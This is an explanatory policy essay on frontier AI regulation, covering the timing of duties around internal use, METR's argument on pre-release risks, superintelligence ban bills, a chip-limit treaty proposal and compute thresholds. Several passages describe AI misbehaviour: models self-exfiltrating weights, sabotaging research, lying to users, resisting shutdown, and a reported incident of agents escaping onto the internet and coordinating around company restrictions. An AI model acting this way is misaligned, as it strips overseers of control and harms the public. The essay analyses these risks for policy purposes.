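# Should AI regulation target extreme capabilities, or risks that exist whether or not a model is released?

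## What an AI rule can target, and when its duties begin

Frontier AI regulation is a young area of law that covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, that September, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on the day California's governor signed SB 53.

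Much AI law follows the pattern of product safety law, in which a manufacturer tests a product, shows that it is safe enough, and then sells it. But AI companies run their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. During that time, a thief can copy the model, an employee can misuse it, or the model can act against its developer's intentions. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want developers' duties to begin before release. Others care mainly about how powerful a model is, wherever it runs, and bills such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act target the highest levels of capability. Public debate often conflates when duties should begin with which capabilities to regulate, but legislators can decide each separately.

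### The basic terms

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. Computers repeatedly feed the model text, code and images, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers count this computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. After training, the weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, with or without the developer's permission.

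A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators usually substitute the amount of computation used in training. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, SB 53 covers models that have general output, suit a wide range of tasks, and took more than 10^26 operations to train on a broad data set. The total includes any later training that modifies the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal from the developer of the Claude models, sets the threshold at 10^25. Among companies above that threshold, it would cover only those that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

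A trigger is the fact or event that makes a legal duty apply. It can be a compute threshold, a test result, the start of internal use, or release. Laws often combine triggers. For example, a duty might apply to a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP once the company offers it to customers.

The word "deployment" causes more confusion than any of these. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses it to mean releasing a system as a standalone model, an application or a service. SB 53 and the RAISE Act likewise use "deploy" only for giving a third party access. But *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, uses "internal deployment" to mean making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Plainer terms are "internal use" for that and "public release" for making a model available to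 customers or the public.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) extend the term "internal use" to released models that a company also runs in-house with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. A rule written only for "unreleased models" would not cover those.

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, though legal definitions differ. But in the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which six companies signed in September 2026, the term refers broadly to AI, following President Trump's preferred name for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

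### From training to published weights

A model becomes worth stealing or worrying about well before training ends, because developers save snapshots of the weights along the way, and each snapshot can be run as a working model. Anthropic used a snapshot of its Mythos Preview model in a trial that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols. The snapshot was "helpful-only", meaning it lacked the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests.

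Storage of a model begins with the first saved copy and lasts until someone deletes the files, even if the company has retired the model or never plans to sell it.

Internal testing comes next, or overlaps with training. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, probe the model for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Internal use follows when employees start to rely on the model for real work such as writing code, running experiments or helping to design its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with a customer's use. An internal research system may read proprietary code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, often with fewer safeguards than a public chatbot, which cannot run code on the company's own servers. The paper also notes that a model can pass from experiment to daily reliance without any single moment that could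 legally be called deployment, which is a problem for any rule that needs a starting date.

When a company first opens a model to outsiders, it may give limited access to chosen partners. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general commercial release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Public release through a hosted service opens a model to anyone who signs up, but the developer keeps the weights and can still filter requests, watch for abuse or switch the service off. A developer that publishes the weights loses that control and cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

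The length of the closed period varies a good deal. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally by 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. For GPT-5, the known figure is the three weeks that outside testers had, and OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. Delaney and colleagues infer that the internal period has shortened, which may be right, but the evidence is only a handful of models.

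The trend could also reverse. A model that speeds up AI research is most valuable to a company whose competitors lack it, and Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of the strongest systems to stay internal, possibly for as long as they are in use. A duty that begins at release would never apply to a model that is kept internal that long.

### Capability and stage are separate choices

A rule-maker has to decide how capable a model must be before the rule applies and at what stage of the model's life the duty begins, and neither decision determines the other.

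California has AI laws at both ends of the capability scale. An older law requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system available to Californians, according to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53. It has no compute threshold, so it covers even a modest image generator, but it applies only to systems that are released. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties apply at different stages. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, explains that a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The Act also requires a safety framework, which must cover how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

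The federal bill shows the problem with deciding which capabilities to regulate without adequately considering when duties should begin. It covers systems trained with 10^26 FLOP and directs evaluators to look for scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing its own aims) and loss of control, both of which can arise inside the company. Yet its main prohibition applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a highly capable model in-house for years without triggering that prohibition. The bill does require developers to hand over code and weights on request, but officials would first need to know which developers to ask.

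The EU's AI Act is an example of the remaining combination. Its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the provider's own use, which Kwon and Casper interpret as covering systems that a company uses only internally. The definition has no capability threshold, but its boundaries remain untested.

| | Duty reaches models before release | Duty begins at release |
|---|---|---|
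| **Only models above a high threshold** | SB 53: the safety framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill): no release without compliance |
| **Any level of capability** | EU AI Act: "putting into service" includes a provider's own use | California's training-data law: documentation before the public gets access |

Companies' voluntary policies draw the same distinction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of a dozen such documents by a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, finds that they set capability thresholds and attach two kinds of measures to them. Security for the weights protects a model in storage, while deployment safeguards limit what users can do with it. OpenAI went further in a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments*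 (2025), saying that a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, or that it expects to reach that level, needs extra safeguards during development, whether or not the company ever releases it. OpenAI added that it had no such model at the time, so the commitment covered an early stage, but its threshold was too high to require any extra safeguards yet.

### Why testing before release is not enough

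METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) is the best-known argument for starting duties earlier. It criticizes the practice of checking a model, and the company's security, shortly before public release. This was then the standard approach among AI companies, among government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and in METR's own earlier work.

That approach comes from consumer products. Carmakers crash-test cars, toymakers check for choking hazards, and drug companies run clinical trials because in each case the main danger falls on the person who uses the product. The same method would work for AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. METR objects that a powerful model can harm people who never use it, just because a company possesses it or runs it internally. The essay gives three ways this could happen.

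One risk that exists even without release is theft. A criminal group or a foreign state could steal the weights, or the methods needed to build a similar model, and use them to cause harm. Preventing this takes good security, and safety tests do little to help. A second risk is misuse by insiders. Employees might use the model for their own ideological or practical ends, and METR adds that society probably does not want a few people deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful AI. Testing that starts after internal use has begun is too late. A third risk is that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It might sabotage further research, copy its own weights off the company's computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. It could do some of this during training, before anyone has scheduled a test.

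These failures need different remedies. Testing does not prevent theft, although it can show how much security a model needs. Testing may be useful against insiders and misbehaving models, with the problem being that companies do it too late, and doing it earlier would recover part of its value. Delaney and colleagues judge that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But its weights can be stolen from the day they exist, and a duty that begins at release does not cover them until then.

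METR makes a related point about reversibility. A company can end the danger from malicious customers by taking a model offline, and it can end the danger from internal use by stopping that use. Stopping a training run does not have the same effect. The weights it has produced remain, and so does the chance that someone will steal them. On this reasoning the decision to train deserves at least as much care as the decision to release, which is the reverse of how product law distributes its attention. (A company could delete the weights, of course, but it has just spent a great deal of money making them.)

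Governments already require strong security from laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and from developers of nuclear technology, long before anyone uses the results. METR wants the same for developers of AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. It objects to secret development on grounds of consent, because a company that develops such a model in secret puts the public at risk without the public's knowledge. Secrecy also leaves people unprepared. For example, someone with an image generator that can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene can fool people who do not know such generators exist and so do not think to distrust the pictures.

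The recommendations follow from the diagnosis:

- Developers should forecast what a planned model will be able to do, and avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle. At a minimum they should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.
- They should secure the weights they already have before they develop more powerful models, and should monitor internal use closely enough to catch both rogue employees and misbehaving AI agents.
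- They should publish how they decide whether to scale up, what dangerous capabilities they find and how they limit the risks. Much stronger protection for whistleblowers would help outsiders trust that companies follow those policies.

METR does not ask companies to reveal everything, because openness can weaken security. It compares the situation to newly found software flaws, which a responsible researcher reports without immediately making them public.

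METR concedes in the essay's footnotes that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. It calls such testing "likely a necessary measure" and says companies should not stop doing it. It emphasises the other measures because they are more neglected. The essay therefore proposes adding earlier rules to those that apply at release, and does not support replacing them.

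In January 2025 the argument for regulating unreleased models rested mostly on reasoning about what could happen. By November 2026, according to Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, risks that had been hypothetical a year earlier were documented. Models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into external databases without authorisation. The incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face happened in the same period. METR has since examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). The idea has also spread beyond AI safety specialists. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public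 releases.

What follows extends METR's reasoning to every stage of a model's life. Here, "misuse by outsiders" means misuse by people the developer has given access to.

| Stage | Theft by outsiders | Insider misuse | Loss of control | Misuse by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Yes, including tampering | Possible | No |
| Storage | Yes | Yes, by copying the weights | No, while nobody runs the model | No |
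| Internal testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes, with wider access to company systems | No |
| Limited access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by chosen partners |
| Public release as a service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published weights | No longer a separate threat | Little advantage over the public | Yes, and the developer cannot shut down other people's copies | Yes, and no recall |

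Only the danger in the last column begins when outsiders get access, which is also the danger that product-style testing handles best. The table does not show how large each danger is, so a small translation model and a system that can break into power grids can both have a "yes" despite posing very different levels of danger.

### The case for putting capability first

The opposing position starts from that gap. It holds that the worst outcomes require extreme capability, so law should concentrate there and put little effort into whether a model has been released. A thief who copies a weak model gains almost nothing, and an employee who abuses one can do little that a public chatbot would not already allow. Stix and colleagues want far more oversight of internal use, but they accept this premise and limit their proposals to highly advanced systems, because small and specialised ones seldom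 pose severe risks even when a company uses them internally. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds the practical argument that only a small number of firms build frontier systems, so the law can keep track of them without a large and immediate expansion of government. Some, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, go beyond regulating capable models and want to regulate the growth of capability itself. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slowing the rate at which models improve so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

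METR's position is closer to this than it may look, since its essay is about powerful AI and does not ask for pathogen-grade security around low-risk systems such as spam filters. The disagreement is over whether a capability threshold is enough by itself. If a law could reliably stop companies from building a sufficiently dangerous model, the stage at which duties begin would hardly matter, because there would be nothing to steal, abuse or lose control of. But such a law would have to define in advance what it forbids. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a self-described sceptic of new AI rules, takes the example of a ban on AI that improves itself. Would it cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline? Without a clear and enforceable definition, Lorica is not sure what such a ban would prohibit.

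## How a ban on superintelligence would work, and the arguments for and against it

American and British lawmakers tried to write such a definition in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Neither is likely to pass. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the American bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law. But both bills are detailed enough to show what a ban would involve.

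In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition only on developing superintelligence, with no fixed time limit. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement left open who would judge whether a consensus existed and how anyone would enforce the prohibition in the meantime. Sanders quoted both the letter and the statement in the findings of an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

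### What the American bill forbids

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence shortly before they introduced the bill. Their short summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as any system that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the full text, introduced on 23 September, covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The definition therefore no longer includes systems that only match human performance.

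A system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with people on other tasks. The summary's example was overthrowing or undermining the US government. This part of the definition could cover a system that is mediocre at most things but can design a pathogen and arrange its release.

The bill prohibits development as well as deployment, and both parts of the definition concern what a system can do. Prosecutors would therefore not have to show that a system had harmed anyone or that its developer had released it.

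The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are signs that a model is approaching superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Accounts differ on what would happen to a model that shows one of them. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Under the 3 September summary, officials would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that the model itself could be kept. Companies would need to know which of these rules applied to them.

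### The pause, the charters and the penalties

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI systems, defined in the section-by-section summary as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies could then build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. They would also have to submit pre-development plans and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle".

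The pre-development plans are close to METR's recommendation that companies forecast a model's capabilities before training it. Final approval follows the older pattern of making the decisive check at release. A company that kept a model for internal use would file a plan and accept monitoring, but might never need final approval. How much the plans would restrain such a company depends on whether the department could reject one.

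A president who disliked the law could not weaken the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, because the condition for ending it would then take longer to meet. Companies that wanted to resume training would have a reason to lobby for a working regulator, but also for a hasty one.

Individuals who violate or try to circumvent the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

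### How officials would find a banned system

An inspector cannot tell what a model can do by looking at a file of weights. Someone has to run the model and test it, and before that someone has to know that it exists. The American summaries say little about this beyond the duty to monitor. The British draft is much more specific. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* splits the road to superintelligence into parts that a government can watch:

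- Compute is a "precursor resource". Major suppliers of AI computing capacity would have to keep a register of their customers, the amount each one uses and, where known, the purpose. Any supplier would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.
- Four "precursor skills" are signs of proximity to superintelligence. They are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the behaviour during training.
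- Automated AI research is a "precursor accelerant". Pursuing it intentionally would be a crime with the same penalties as building superintelligence.

Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to any AI system and test it while forbidding the company to observe or record the test. This secrecy would make it harder for a company to train its model to pass. The Home Secretary could suspend an activity that risked contributing to superintelligence. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction for up to six months at a time, even to a company that had broken no law.

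After a conviction for building superintelligence, the court would have to order the forfeiture and destruction of the weights, partly trained models, training data, specialised code, hardware and every backup, except items needed as evidence. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The offence covers recklessness as well as intent, and the draft presumes a substantial risk when someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill. A company that trained a model to be better at hacking would therefore start at a disadvantage in court, even if it had no plan to build superintelligence.

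Heavy penalties make breaches harder to detect, because they give developers a strong reason to hide a possible breach or to avoid running the test that would reveal it. The British draft tries to counter this by protecting whistleblowers and by reducing the liability of developers who took the required precautions and then reported an accidental breach. The sponsors' summary of the American bill lists no similar measures, although the bill's penalties include dissolving the company.

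### An international agreement that limits chips

A national ban leaves developers in other countries free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a worldwide ban would need. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the resources used to build superintelligence, which avoids the problem of testing for it.

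The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already available to the public. They argue that the limit should be conservative because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

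Verification depends on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones that few companies can make. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and informants. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Outside monitored facilities, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which was worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inside those facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.

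An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps half that in a real training run. At that rate, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the 16-chip limit protects the outright prohibition well. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so a small group could use uninspected chips for a run that legally required approval.

Limits on computing power also weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and would then need no approval. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

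For this reason the agreement would also restrict research into more capable general AI. Governments would enforce this through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes, which would be feasible because few people, perhaps tens of thousands at most, have the skills to contribute. The proposal calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" and includes it only on the view that a limit on computing power would fail without it. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then possibly direct action to disrupt their projects. The restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving problems in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

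### Why supporters want to stop development, not just release

Supporters of a ban start with how developers make AI models. A model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can give it a particular goal by editing its weights by hand. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick current models into ignoring their safeguards, and that models exploit loopholes and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. If companies cannot reliably prevent these failures in today's models, supporters see no reason to trust them with a system that can outthink its supervisors.

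The next step in the argument is that the harm from superintelligence could be irreversible. Sobel described superintelligence to parliament as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". Regulators usually improve the rules after a product injures people and its maker recalls it. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even very serious harms from AI that remains a tool, such as cyberattacks, wars and engineered diseases. But a system that could copy itself, resist shutdown and permanently disempower people might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

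This is why supporters think even a modest probability of catastrophe is enough to justify a ban. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions, and the researchers could all be wrong in the same direction, but the supporters' argument does not depend on an exact figure. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

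If a system is dangerous as soon as it runs, checks at release come too late. The sponsors' announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that this happened during a safety exercise, so an approval requirement at release would not have prevented it. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape containment before release. It is weaker evidence that nobody could recall a more capable system, because OpenAI did eventually find these agents, and the claim about recall still depends on reasoning about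 systems more capable than they were.

A law that prohibits development also covers the period between training and release. If building a system is illegal, then so is possessing it, testing it or using it inside the company, and no one needs to decide when "deployment" began. A ban therefore targets both extreme capabilities and unreleased models, but it applies only to systems above its capability threshold.

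Tests can show that a system is superintelligent only once it exists, and the argument for the ban is that by then it may be too late. The bills would order such a system destroyed, which assumes that the authorities can still do so. Supporters can reply that the destruction order is a last resort, and that the pause, the precursor rules and the threat of prison should stop developers much earlier. That reply is reasonable, but it means the ban would depend mainly on those earlier measures, and the prohibition on superintelligence itself would rarely apply if they succeeded. Scher and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their agreement. They want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would be far more intrusive.

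Scher and colleagues doubt that companies could instead use AI to solve the control problem first. Early human-level systems might not be capable enough to solve it quickly, more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on, and either kind might pursue its own goals while supposedly helping. They concede that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. Some people inside the companies are also uneasy. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

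The sponsors also say they are holding AI companies to their own promises. OpenAI and Meta said in 2025 that they would halt development if their models became too dangerous for the available safeguards, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Casar told reporters that relying on each company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

### Which systems would the definition cover?

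OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar published their summary. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about human level. Under the summary's "match or exceed" wording, a prosecutor could have used that remark to argue that Astra was already illegal. The sponsors removed "match" from the text, which answered this objection whether or not they had it in mind.

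This helps, but it does not settle which people a system must outperform, or at which tasks. A model might outperform the average adult on most written tests but still do worse than specialists in every field. The result also depends on the tasks chosen, since a model might outperform people on exam questions but not at running a business for a year. Sanders has also described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human", which is a far higher threshold than the one in his bill.

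An early ControlAI policy brief proposed prohibiting AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The group's later proposals focus on what a system could do to a state instead of how it compares with people. One of them, the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency.

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | What officials would have to establish |
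|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Performance compared with people, or ability to cause catastrophe |
| The same bill as introduced, according to Stan | Beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Performance compared with people, or ability to cause catastrophe |
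| ControlAI, draft British ban | Could seriously damage UK security by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Ability to overcome state authorities |
| ControlAI, shutdown amendment | Could compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability | All three abilities |
| Scher and colleagues | Substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Only the amount of computation used in training, since the agreement sets its limits there |

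A definition based on effects is closer to the actual danger because it excludes harmless abilities, such as writing better poetry than people do. But nobody can safely and fully test whether a system could defeat a government, so evaluators would have to infer this from separate skills such as hacking and manipulation. The British wording could also cover more than its drafters intend. A court might have to decide whether a model such as Mythos Preview, which is skilled at hacking, "can" seriously damage national security by getting around the police or the intelligence services.

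The precursor rules have the same problem, but worse. If current models already lie to their users at times, a ban on any system able to deceive humans would ban products that millions of people use, whereas a duty to monitor and reduce deception would not. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would postpone the choice. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Energy to establish the Advanced*, its testing programme would give Congress data on emerging risks as AI approaches human-level ability. Postponing it is sensible if there is time to gather the data, which supporters of an immediate ban doubt.

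### What a ban would cost

Opponents argue that a ban would give up large benefits. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* calls superintelligence central to productivity, military capability and scientific progress, and recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. Nobody has announced a superintelligent system, so its benefits remain predictions. The immediate loss would be the more capable ordinary models that companies could not build during a pause.

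Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using existing models and would exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars. This approach works well for a narrow system that reads X-rays, but less well for research that relies on steady improvement in general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues list lost AI capabilities among the drawbacks of their plan.

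The size of the loss also depends on how long a ban lasts. The October 2025 statement would allow superintelligence once scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it, and Scher and colleagues set out similar conditions. The Sanders-Casar ban would be permanent unless Congress repealed it. The bill gives developers no standard to meet, so superintelligence would stay illegal even if someone found a convincing solution to the control problem.

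Enforcing a ban also carries political risks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor data centres. They answer that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because under current conditions between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, but if it is decades away or impossible, the public would be under surveillance without benefiting from it.

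### Rivals abroad

Inside Telecom compares a ban to "unilateral disarmament", and President Trump describes AI as a race the United States has to win. Some of the best support for this objection comes from Scher and colleagues, who want a halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the late-2025 frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

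Supporters reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build something that no one can control. But that doesn't justify a ban in only one country, because if superintelligence is uncontrollable, one built in China or France would threaten Americans as much as one built in the United States. A six-month delay would be worth having mainly if governments used it to negotiate.

The sponsors seem to accept this. Their bill would direct the State Department and the new department to pursue international agreements, with export controls as part of the effort. Sanders's data centre bill would apply stronger pressure by prohibiting the export of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. It also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in 2026 that they would favour slowing or pausing if other countries did the same. In an article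 for PoliticsHome, Sobel admits that a British ban may not produce an international agreement by itself, but expects it to force the government to deal with the threat.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also worries about superintelligence but did not endorse the American bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach", which he did not describe in the statement quoted by Roll Call. But three weeks earlier he had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal, which suggests the disagreement is partly about whether a domestic ban should come before an international one. Casar said people in the technology industry had objected to a mandatory domestic pause on the same grounds.

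### Dangers below the line

A ban only on superintelligence would not address many of the dangers that METR described. A model could help a thief attack a hospital's computers, or help an employee design a weapon, without outperforming people in most domains. Today's frontier models would remain legal to keep and use, and thieves would still have reason to steal their weights.

The Sanders-Casar bill partly addresses this. Its pause would stop companies from building new systems above 10^25 operations, whether or not those systems were close to superintelligence, and its precursor rules directly cover weapons design and deception. Charters and pre-development plans would then apply to models well below the ban's threshold. The bill therefore combines a capability ban with a licensing system, and most of its practical effect in the first few years would come from the licensing.

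The gaps concern existing models. The sponsors' summary does not mention theft of weights or misuse by staff. The sponsors do promise rules for "safe and secure development", so the department could require better security, but perhaps not until it had hired staff and written the rules. In the meantime, the pause could make theft more attractive. A stolen frontier model normally loses value within months as better ones appear. If American companies stopped building better models, a stolen copy would stay near the frontier for longer, at least until foreign developers moved ahead.

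ControlAI's draft restricts more work below the line, because its precautions against improving hacking or weapons skills would apply to any developer whose work might improve them, whatever the size of the model. This would make some ordinary research legally risky. For example, a company that builds AI to help customers find and fix flaws in their software is improving the same skill that an attacker would use. Intended benefits would be no defence to the main development offence, and the draft leaves the government to write regulations that keep the burden on such a company proportionate to the risk.

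## Measuring capability for legal purposes: compute, tests and developer size

A ban on superintelligence and a licence for frontier models both require someone to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Legislators can use training compute, test results or the size of the company that built the model. Each of these measures misses some dangerous models and catches some harmless ones, and how much these errors matter depends on the threat.

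### How to count training compute

For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token during training. It performs about two (a multiplication and an addition) to produce an output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

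Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 1% below 10^26, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws, so a developer could train the model and stay outside those laws. Training the same model on a tenth of the tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers estimates of training compute based on a model's design or on the hardware used. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example of each. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. Another model took 370,000 hours of H100 chip time, which the Commission converts to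 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That figure implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed.

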